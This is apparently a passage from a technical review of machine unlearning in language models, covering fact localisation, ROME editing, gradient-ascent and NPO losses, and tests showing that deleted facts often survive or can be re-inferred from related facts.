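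They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring an MLP's output at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more than the MLPs.

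From this they inferred that the MLPs in the middle layers look up properties of the subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports that replacing the subject's vectors with versions from early layers, before the lookup, made attention extract the right answer up to 50% less often. After the lookup, the subject's vector also seems to hold many properties at once. Just before attention extracted the right answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words that the vector pointed to, and attention moved it to first place.

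These experiments used older models trained only to predict text. Developers now train models further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and this post-training might change where facts are stored. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by swapping vectors between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They mapped the tokens and layers where a swap could change the model's output from false to true. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 on seven datasets. Vectors from the original model also nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, so post-training seems to keep the old representations and add new ones.

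These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity. Du and colleagues averaged over many statements and set the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing, so they compared broad patterns rather than the location of any single fact. They also measured vectors, not weights. Still, the result makes it unlikely that teaching a model to refuse a question moves the answer somewhere else, let alone deletes it. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) contrast this fairly orderly retrieval with toxicity, a disposition whose traces change direction from layer to layer. They found that an unlearning objective designed for knowledge hardly reduced toxic output.

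### Rewriting one association

If a middle-layer MLP looks up facts, it should be possible to change a fact by changing that MLP. Meng and colleagues tested this with rank-one model editing (ROME).

An MLP first turns the incoming vector into a longer list of neuron activations, k. A matrix W then turns these into the output, Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. Suppose the columns of a matrix K are the keys already in use and those of V are their values. To store a new value v\* under the key k\*, they look for the matrix Ŵ that makes ‖ŴK − V‖ as small as possible while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\*. The solution is

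Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ, which they estimate from Wikipedia text, records which activations tend to occur together. The added term is one column times one row, hence "rank-one". Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the value shifts by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

so the side effects depend on how much k resembles k\* once C has discounted the usual correlations. For example, let C be [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the same numbers as in the LEACE example, and let k\* be (1, 0). The fraction then equals k₁ − k₂/2. The key (1, 2) keeps its old value exactly, although it overlaps with k\*, because its first activation is just what its second would predict. The key (0, 1) is less typical, and its value moves by half the size of the edit in the opposite direction.

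The key for a subject is the average activation at the last token of its name, over 50 short random contexts. Meng and colleagues find the value by searching for an MLP output that leads the model to produce the new object. They add a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle, for instance, as a tower.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME by inserting falsehoods, since a model can't have learned those already. On 7,500 test cases with GPT-2 XL, the edited model assigned a higher probability to the new object than to the true one 100% of the time for the original wording and 96.4% for paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true object was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also reached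 100% on the original wording, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects. After one edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, an error the unedited model had also made.

ROME's drawback as a deletion method is that it needs a new answer to put in place of the old one, whereas unlearning does not, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out about editing in general in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. By the strict standard, a model that calls Pierre Curie a physician has moved away from the retrained model, which would just be less sure of his profession. ROME also edits one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, so an edit to one layer might outweigh a second copy in another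 without removing it.

A successful edit is poor evidence that the edited weights are where the fact was stored. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had picked out. But *LACUNA*, by Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), cites *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) as evidence that an edit's success does not causally depend on targeting the located weights. Causal tracing shows where information passes through the model during recall, and a developer may be able to intercept that information at several other points.

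### Lowering the probability of an answer

The other family of methods doesn't look for the fact at all. It takes a forget set of prompts x and answers y and adjusts all the weights, or a chosen subset, until the answers become improbable. Gradient ascent does this by minimising

L_GA = E[log p(y | x)]

where p is the model's probability and E is the average over the forget set.

The loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing p down at full strength long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The loss also has no term that preserves the model's other outputs.

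In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) suggest a further cause. A sentence to be forgotten consists mostly of ordinary words, and the loss penalises "when", "did" and "get" along with the name and the date. They deleted one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. In models that had collapsed after too much unlearning, deleting any one word no longer made a difference, and the output was nonsense such as a row of dots.

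This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues support it mainly with examples. If penalising ordinary words were the main problem, restricting the loss to the informative words should help a lot. Deeb and Roger tried this with dates, computing the loss only on the year, and found no significant difference. However, their methods already included some protection for other knowledge, so penalising common words may still matter when gradient ascent is used without that protection.

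The usual protection is gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the forget loss itself. It starts from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, while comparing it with a frozen copy of itself. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats every answer in the forget set as rejected and drops the preferred one. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the frozen copy, the loss is

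L_NPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + r^β)]

with β a positive constant. As *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes, this loss has a lower bound, so pushing an already improbable answer further down gains almost nothing. The gradient makes the difference from gradient ascent clearer:

gradient of L_NPO = E[w · gradient of log p(y | x)], where w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Gradient ascent has w = 1 throughout. NPO also starts at w = 1, because r is 1 before any unlearning. With β = 1, once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, w is about 0.02 and the push has nearly stopped. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.77 at that point. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also points out.

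A later variant, SimNPO, drops the frozen copy and adjusts for answer length. The size of its updates depends on the answer's current probability rather than on how far that probability has fallen, so answers that were improbable from the start get only small updates.

NPO's fading push preserves more of the model's general ability than gradient ascent does, but removes less of the target knowledge. Yamashita and colleagues applied both losses to encyclopedia text about real people and measured general ability as average accuracy on seven benchmarks. For Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.0% with gradient ascent and to 57.1% with NPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 57.6% to 43.0% with gradient ascent and to 52.7% with NPO. But after NPO, the Llama model could still complete 19.8% of the facts about the target person, compared with none after gradient ascent.

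### Everything about one person

A request to delete a person covers many facts, and the people handling it may not know which ones the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues consider such requests much harder than deleting given sentences, because they also require managing the connections between one person or thing and others. Yamashita and colleagues use the model itself to generate the forget set (the examples to be unlearned), in two forms.

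In each round, they prompt the current model for subject-relation-object triplets about the person and keep those that the original model accepts as true. They turn each triplet into a sentence and penalise only the part after the person's name. For Harry Potter, the loss would apply to "defeated Voldemort" but not to the name. Because the list is new in each round, it can include facts that earlier rounds missed. They also prompt the original model once for a prose description of the person and penalise those sentences in full. The loss can be either gradient ascent or NPO.

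They tested the method on 30 real people, one at a time. They counted how often the model could name the person from a description and how often it could complete a fact about the person, using only items the original model had answered correctly. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Naming the target (%) | Facts about the target (%) | Naming others (%) | Facts about others (%) |
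|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on encyclopedia text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| NPO on encyclopedia text | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 31.4 |
| Triplets and descriptions, with NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 84.5 |
| Triplets only, with gradient ascent | 80.1 | 23.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 |
| Descriptions only, with gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 33.1 |

The two forms complement each other. After removal with triplets alone, the model could still usually name the person from a description. Removal with descriptions alone erased everything the test measured, but also most of what the model knew about other people.

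Another result makes it doubtful that the method deletes facts one by one. The triplets that the Mistral model produced covered only 38% of the facts it could demonstrably recall about the target, yet its accuracy on the full set fell to zero. The descriptions may have included some of the facts missing from the triplets. Either the deletion spread from some facts about a person to the rest, or the model learned not to answer questions about that person. The scores only measure output, so they can't distinguish these explanations. Giving the model a list of relations to fill in raised the coverage to 88%. Forgetting was again complete, but the model now kept 89.1% of the facts about other people, so a fuller list at least makes the method more selective.

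### Retraining on some of the deleted facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning deletes facts or only hides them. They take a set of independent facts, apply an unlearning method to all of them, and split them at random into two parts, T and V. Then they retrain the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V. The facts in T don't help predict those in V, so this retraining can't teach the model the facts in V. If accuracy on V recovers, the retraining must have undone a general suppression of answers, and the facts must still have been in the weights.

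The retraining never includes the facts being tested, which avoids a weakness of using relearning speed as a measure. When a model quickly relearns deleted facts from those same facts, it is hard to tell how quickly it would have learned them for the first time.

They used four datasets, mainly with Llama 3 8B:

- Years: major events of the twentieth century and when they happened.
- MMLU: a standard exam-style benchmark, regrouped into ten subject categories that share little information. Four categories served as T, one as V and the other five as the retain set.
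- WMDP-Deduped: 785 of the 3,260 biological and cyber security questions in WMDP. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, because either kind would let T give away answers in V.
- Random Birthdays: invented names with random years of birth, which they first taught to the model by fine-tuning.

T had 628 questions and V had 157. Each question had four choices, so guessing scores 25%. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions.

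They compared three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training the model on every wrong answer to each question. RMU, also covered in the section on disabling capabilities, disturbs the model's internal vectors on unwanted topics. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%.

Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forget set, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V close to its original level for all three datasets of facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger summarise this as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. This rate was at least 88% for every method.

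The rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original margin over guessing. On the Years data, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain the result.

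To check the test, the researchers built a model that was certain to retain facts after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on random birthdays until it answered 98% correctly. Then they applied gradient difference to only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays brought it back to 83%.

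A good result on this test is weaker evidence than a bad one because, as Deeb and Roger note, a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. The test also needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, and they point out that a capability such as coding is hard to divide into independent halves.

### The birthdays that did not come back

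The results differed for the fourth dataset, random birthdays, where the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, this is not much better than guessing. It is also close to the result for a control model that had never seen any of the birthdays, which scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. By this test, those two methods had removed the information, but RMU had not.

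In an earlier version of their paper, Deeb and Roger reported that retraining recovered the birthdays too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, retraining failed to recover most of the birthdays. They published the correction with the paper, and their conclusions about facts from pretraining did not change.

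Their tentative explanation is that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. Another possible explanation is the kind of fact. The birthdays are arbitrary, independent and confined to a small set of texts, whereas the date of a famous event may have appeared thousands of times in the training data, in different contexts. The experiment changes both the stage of training and the kind of fact, so it can't show which one matters. A direct comparison would need equally obscure facts learned during pretraining.

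On either explanation, the result is a problem for benchmarks built on invented facts. TOFU requires researchers to fine-tune a model on its invented facts before removing them. This keeps the compute needed for the retrained reference model low and guarantees that no other text reveals the answers. But a method could do well on TOFU by reversing a recent, shallow change and still fail to remove something the model learned in pretraining.

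Experiments by Yamashita and colleagues suggest the same, though they weren't designed to compare the two cases. When plain gradient ascent was used to remove TOFU's fictional people from the models, average accuracy on the general benchmarks fell by 2.6 points for Mistral-7B and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. For real people, it fell by 17.2 and 14.6 points. The texts differed in other ways too, so this is only a hint. Deeb and Roger's evidence is also limited, since they found the overestimate on a single dataset and with two of three methods. Even so, a good score on TOFU shouldn't count as evidence about facts learned in pretraining until someone has tested the method on such facts.

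### How precisely the updates hit the stored fact

Whether unlearning changes the weights that hold a fact is hard to check, because nobody knows which weights those are. Using a localisation method to find them would only show whether that method and the unlearning method agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding in advance which weights will hold the facts.

The researchers took partly trained open OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the weights, scattered at random through the model except for a few parts, such as the last two layters. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights,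 the models didn't memorise enough. Three groups then formed the forget set, and the other three formed the retain set. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, phone number, birth city and driving-licence number), the forget set contained 100 people whose details the model had demonstrably learned.

To measure precision, they scored every weight by how much and in what direction unlearning changed it. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' share scores higher than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They tried several ways of scoring and reported the most favourable one for each unlearning method.

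They tested SimNPO and two methods that first try to locate the facts, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME that restricts its edits to avoid changing other stored facts. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to update. For comparison, they ran gradient difference with the correct weights supplied, which they call OracleGrad. The table shows the results for email addresses. "Reproduced" is the share of tokens in the correct answer that the model still predicts, and the MMLU column gives the change in percentage points.

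| Model and method | Reproduced, forget set (%) | Reproduced, retain set (%) | Change in MMLU | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
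| 7B, SimNPO | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

On the larger model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad's forgetting and retention scores, yet its changes were no more concentrated on the right weights than random changes would be. SimNPO's changes were only slightly more concentrated there, and it lowered the 7B model's MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail.

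Boglioni and colleagues then gave the unlearned models some further training on other people's details and counted how many of the supposedly forgotten email addresses the models produced. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many, SimNPO fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. They conclude that precise changes to the weights are associated with real erasure. The results for phone and licence numbers fit this conclusion less well. SimNPO resisted leaking them as well as OracleGrad did, although it was poor at targeting the right weights, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model. OracleGrad shows that knowing the right weights makes good unlearning easy, even with a simple loss, but not that a method without this knowledge must fail.

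The design is also somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes only a few early and middle layers, where causal tracing suggests that facts are ordinarily stored. *LACUNA* places its facts at random across nearly the whole model, so AlphaEdit cannot edit most of the target weights. But when Boglioni and colleagues checked precision within only the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit, it was no better.

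*LACUNA* can't show whether facts from ordinary training occupy a small set of weights, because the experimenters chose where to put its test facts. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that facts from ordinary training may not, and suggest confining sensitive material to known weights during training instead of searching for it later. The ordering by difficulty that Barez and colleagues proposed depends partly on knowledge being localised. So far, causal tracing supports localisation only for the vectors involved in recall, and no method tested here has found the weights that store the facts.

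## Facts that can be worked out from other facts

Even if a developer found and cleared the weights that store a fact, the model might still be able to work it out from other facts it keeps.

Suppose a developer wants to keep fact C from a model. Deleting C is not enough if three things are true:

1. The model knows two other facts, A and B.
2. A and B together imply C.
3. The model can draw the inference.

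The developer could delete A or B as well, disable the model's ability to reason, or stop it from inferring C from A and B without changing the rest of its reasoning.

Whether rederiving C counts as a failure depends on the aim. Strict unlearning permits the inference if the retain set contains A and B, because a model retrained on that set could also infer C. A developer who wants C gone whatever its source has to go further and decide how far, since the training data doesn't determine this. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

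### Two routes to a grandmother

Suppose a model knows four facts about an invented family:

- (1) Ada is Ben's mother.
- (2) Ben is Carl's father.
- (3) Ada is Eve's grandmother.
- (4) Eve is Carl's full sister.

The developer wants to delete "Ada is Carl's grandmother". This follows from facts 1 and 2, and also from facts 3 and 4, so the developer must also delete at least one fact from each pair, and any of the four possible combinations is enough.

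Once we add fact 5, that Ben is Eve's father, deleting facts 2 and 3 no longer works. Facts 4 and 5 imply that Ben is Carl's father, and with fact 1 this makes Ada Carl's grandmother. Deleting facts 1 and 4 still leaves enough for a good guess that Ada is Carl's grandmother. Carl and Eve still share a father and Ada is still Eve's grandmother, so the guess is right unless Ada is the mother of Eve's mother and Carl has a different mother. The only safe pairs to delete are facts 1 and 3, which are the only facts about Ada in the model, and facts 2 and 4, which are the only ones about Carl.

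The general rule is to delete at least one premise from every route, including routes that first rebuild a deleted premise. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, state it formally. Let K be the facts the model knows, R a set of inference rules, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from K by applying the rules repeatedly. Removing a set of facts U "deeply unlearns" a fact k if

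k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

The set U is minimal if deleting only part of it would still let the target fact be worked out from the facts that remain. A fact can have many minimal sets. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 such sets for more than half the facts in their invented families, and deeply unlearning one fact could require deleting more than ten facts.

### Deleting the premises too

To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and fine-tuned four models on these facts. They also wrote 48 rules, such as "if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child", though this rule fails for stepchildren. They tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with each of four methods. Recall was the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured on whichever minimal set gave the highest recall. Accuracy was the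 share of all facts outside that set that the model kept.

No method reached 0.8 on both measures. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B had the best result, keeping 77% of the other facts once recall was at least 0.8. The models were small by current standards. The experiment did not test whether they could make the deductions themselves, and the scores come from applying the rules to the facts that the models could still state.

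Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on real facts in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. For each of two models, they chose 200 facts the model had learned that also appear in YAGO3-10, a large collection of subject-relation-object triplets built mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they gathered the related facts that the model still affirmed, in chains of up to three steps, and had another model rate from 0 to 5 how well the deleted fact could be inferred from them. Counting these related facts reduced the measured effect of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings, and by over 30% in more than half.

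In one of their examples, a model had apparently lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These facts make the deleted one a reasonable guess, but they don't imply it. So for real facts, the second premise of the argument often holds only to a degree. The ratings also measure what a capable outsider could infer from the model's answers, which may be more than the model would infer on its own.

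Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, turn the general rule into a method. They ask the model about people and things connected with the subject, and add names that its answer left out but that they can decode from its internal representations. They follow these connections towards the object, and use a language model to discard chains that don't support the target. Finally, they look for a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose deletion breaks every remaining chain. A fact's weight rises with the model's confidence in it.

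They tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books for each of two recent models, choosing the facts with the most supporting routes. The table gives their results for gradient ascent. "Routes weakened" runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact on each route fell. "Neighbours" is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same, and "Reasoning" is accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

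| Model and deleted facts | Routes weakened | Neighbours | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, none | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, target only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, target and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B, none | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Gemma4-31B, target only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
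| Gemma4-31B, target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma4-31B, target and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Choosing premises carefully clearly helps, above all on Gemma. But on Qwen, deleting the target alone had already weakened the routes by 0.799. Gradient ascent seems so imprecise that it rarely leaves A and B intact, even when aimed only at the target. When Wang and colleagues trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, deleting the target alone scored only 0.109. Adding the minimum cut raised the score to 0.789, but reasoning accuracy fell to 0.622.

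The method can break only the routes it finds. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid routes, while a search of relations extracted from the books found 2,794. Its average score on Qwen also fell from 0.99 to 0.73 as the number of targets in a request rose from 50 to 200.

### Disabling inference, or blocking one step

The Gemma row with zeros gives some idea of what a model without inference would be like. That model had a perfect forgetting score, and its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 76.0% to 73.8%, but it solved none of the reasoning tasks. It may have lost the ability to write usable answers rather than the ability to reason, but nobody would want to deploy it either way. Wu and colleagues also point out that even if a model can't make inferences, a user who gets A and B from it can deduce C without its help.

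Blocking only the step from A and B to C has the same weakness, but would do far less damage if it worked. It may not work, because training tends to favour simple functions, and the rule "a parent's parent is a grandparent" is simpler without an exception for Ada and Carl. Training might therefore block the step for only some wordings, or damage the rule more generally.

I̶t̶ is too strong to conclude that a model can't learn such an exception.

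Models learn many exceptions, such as irregular verbs and birds that can't fly, but the training data supports those. An exception made to remove a fact would contradict other facts still stored in the model. A shallow change therefore seems more likely than a deeper one, though nobody has shown that a deeper one is impossible.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. They wrote questions in six logical forms that use a deleted fact as a hidden step. For example, if the deleted fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask on which continent he held citizenship. Accuracy fell unevenly across the forms, whereas it should have fallen about equally if unlearning had blocked the fact everywhere. On Llama 3.1 8B, negative preference optimisation reduced accuracy on direct questions by 72% of its original value, but by only 27%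 on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy by 72% on direct questions and 89% on backward ones, but by only 33% on questions answered by elimination.

So blocking a fact in one kind of inference doesn't guarantee that it is blocked in another. The test is indirect because it uses the deleted fact as a premise rather than the conclusion, and a model might guess "Europe" from a French-sounding name.

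### Ripple effects

Researchers call the effects of a change on other facts ripple effects, some of which are desirable. RippleEdits, a hand-labelled benchmark from 2023, tests whether an edit carries over to the facts it implies (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, *RippleBench*, 2025). If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes this sort of logical generalisation as the most challenging category. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports that unlearning mostly fails to spread beyond its target, while edits can spread too far.

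Rinberg and colleagues measured how unlearning a whole body of knowledge affects related knowledge. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions from related Wikipedia articles, sorted by how similar each article was to the topic. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell most on questions near the target and generally fell less on more distant ones, although the gradient difference method caused steep losses at every distance.

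Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on their closest neighbours, including questions about the same topic in different words. So much of the knowledge that could support an inference probably survived. But two articles can be similar without the facts in one implying those in the other, so we can't tell from the curves which surviving facts could be used to infer the removed ones.

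### Scientific claims

Scientific claims are a harder case than family relationships because they depend on one another in less regular ways. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, extracted 438 claims from papers in computer science and medicine and from retracted papers. They wrote up to eight questions about each claim and divided the questions into two sets. If unlearning one set removes the claim itself, the model should also fail the other set.

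Unlearning one set of questions mostly didn't lower accuracy on the other set much. Gradient difference on one set of computer science questions reduced OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on that set from 94.2% to 58.2%, but on the other set only from 89.2% to 88.2%. In one of the exceptions, on retracted papers, negative preference optimisation with a retain set reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the other set from 76.2% to 12.8%. Its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 64.8% to 51.1%, so this may have been general damage as much as removal of the claims.

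Some questions paired an assertion with a reason and asked whether each was true and whether the reason explained the assertion. After unlearning, the models often labelled both statements correctly but answered that the reason did not explain the assertion. Paul and colleagues suggest that the facts survived but the relations between them degraded. If so, unlearning can accidentally weaken a model's inferences, even among claims it should keep, while a user can still reconnect the facts.

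The evidence for this is still limited. After unlearning with gradient difference, OLMo got 33% of these questions wrong on claims from cited papers that it was supposed to retain, compared with 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. But the original model got about 9% of all the retained questions on cited papers wrong, and results are broken down by question type only for the unlearned models, so questions about explanations may have been harder from the start.

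### Facts that no training text states

A model can also learn C without any text that states it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early example from 2023, in which a model fine-tuned on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German, answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. In a 2024 experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, each training example gave only part of the information needed to identify something. Together the examples were enough, just as several distances from an unnamed city can identify it when one distance would leave many candidates. The models could also use what they had inferred in quite different tasks.

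Later work found that models make similar inferences about their own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved more generally as if it were living in that century. A forget set of texts that state C would miss all such cases.

Models don't always make such inferences during training. *Behemoth* (2026) trained models on invented facts of the form "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". A model that derived the third fact from the first two would need little extra capacity, since the links between employers and towns take only about 41,000 bits. But adding the implied facts reduced the largest set of people that a model could learn with 97% accuracy by a third, apparently because the model stored many of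 those facts separately. To remove a fact stored this way, a developer would have to delete the stored copy and also prevent the model from deriving it from the other two facts, which the model might still do when it writes out its reasoning.

### Better reasoning, harder deletion

Adding a rule to R can make Ω(K, R) larger but never smaller, so a better reasoner can have more routes to C. The developer must either delete more premises, including ones that are useful elsewhere, or limit how the model reasons about the subject. The second option means limiting a capability, which is harder than deleting a fact.

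No experiment described here measures this trend directly. Wu and colleagues found that three of their four methods worked better on the larger models, with accuracy about 0.1 higher at the same recall. But they applied the same 48 rules to every model, so their scores couldn't reflect any difference in reasoning ability. A direct test would keep the facts fixed and vary how well the model can reason.

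The argument also doesn't apply to facts that nothing else implies. However well a model reasons, it can't work out a stranger's driving-licence number from their name and occupation. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable data. The results on scientific claims are consistent with this. When unlearning one set of questions also affected the other, the claims tended to come from papers with fewer citations, which other texts had presumably repeated less often.

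A rare fact can still be hard to remove if the model can infer it from other facts. For example, a person's home town may appear in only one document, but a model could easily infer it from the school they attended and the local paper that announced their wedding.

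## What a procedural capability is

The ability to work out someone's home town from their school and local paper is separate from any facts about that person. A model can use this ability on people it has never read about, so deleting facts about one person doesn't remove it. To remove the ability, a developer first has to define it and specify how to test whether a model has it.

A procedural capability is the ability to carry out a kind of task correctly on new instances, by steps that need not have appeared together in training. As with attributes, we can test a claim about a capability only after specifying the family of tasks, how to draw instances from it, what the model may use (tools, written reasoning, several attempts), and how often it must succeed. "The model can multiply" is too vague to test, but we can check whether the model multiplies two random eight-digit numbers correctly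 95% of the time when it writes out its working but doesn't run code. The same model might fail if it had to answer without writing out its working.

### Tests that recall cannot pass

The basic test of a procedural capability is success on new instances. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, far more than any training set could contain, so a model that multiplies random pairs correctly must be calculating. Two-digit numbers form only 8,100 pairs, and a model could have memorised all of them. Published benchmarks have a similar weakness. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) points out that benchmark questions often appear in training data, and that even reworded copies can raise a model's score.

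A stricter test requires steps that the model has not seen together. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) uses puzzles from linguistics olympiads. One puzzle gives sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with translations. In the first sentence, a dog ("ofi'at") chases a cat ("kowi'ã"). In the second, the cat ("kowi'at") chases the dog ("ofi'ã"). The third, "Ofi'at shoha", means that the dog stinks.

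To translate "The cat stinks", the solver must work out that the ending "-at" marks the subject and combine "kowi'at" from the second sentence with "shoha" from the third. The answer, "Kowi'at shoha", appears in none of the examples. The puzzle works as a test only if the model has read little Chickasaw, so an invented language would be safer.

Another test is to give the model a new program with one bug, or a new proof with one false step, and ask it to find and repair the mistake. Someone who has only memorised the right result can tell that the answer is wrong, but not where the mistake is. Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it, since a strong chess player may still be bad at explaining a blunder.

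Finally, we can change the format, for example by describing a chess position as a list of pieces and squares instead of a sequence of moves. This rules out verbatim recall. But a model can also recall a well-learned fact when it is reworded, so changing the format tests for a skill only if the instances are also new. A model that has the skill may also fail because it can't read the new format.

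An improvement from step-by-step writing is not always a sign of skill. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that written reasoning also helps models answer plain factual questions. The reasoning mostly listed candidate answers and related facts, and rarely contained a multi-step derivation. Supplying those facts helped Gemini 2.5 Flash even with its reasoning switched off.

### Planning the synthesis of paracetamol

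A single capability, such as synthesis planning (working out how to make a compound from available materials), can have very different parts. The painkiller paracetamol is simple enough to show these parts, but textbooks describe how to make it, so a model that gives the route may only be reciting it. A real test would use a harmless molecule with no published route.

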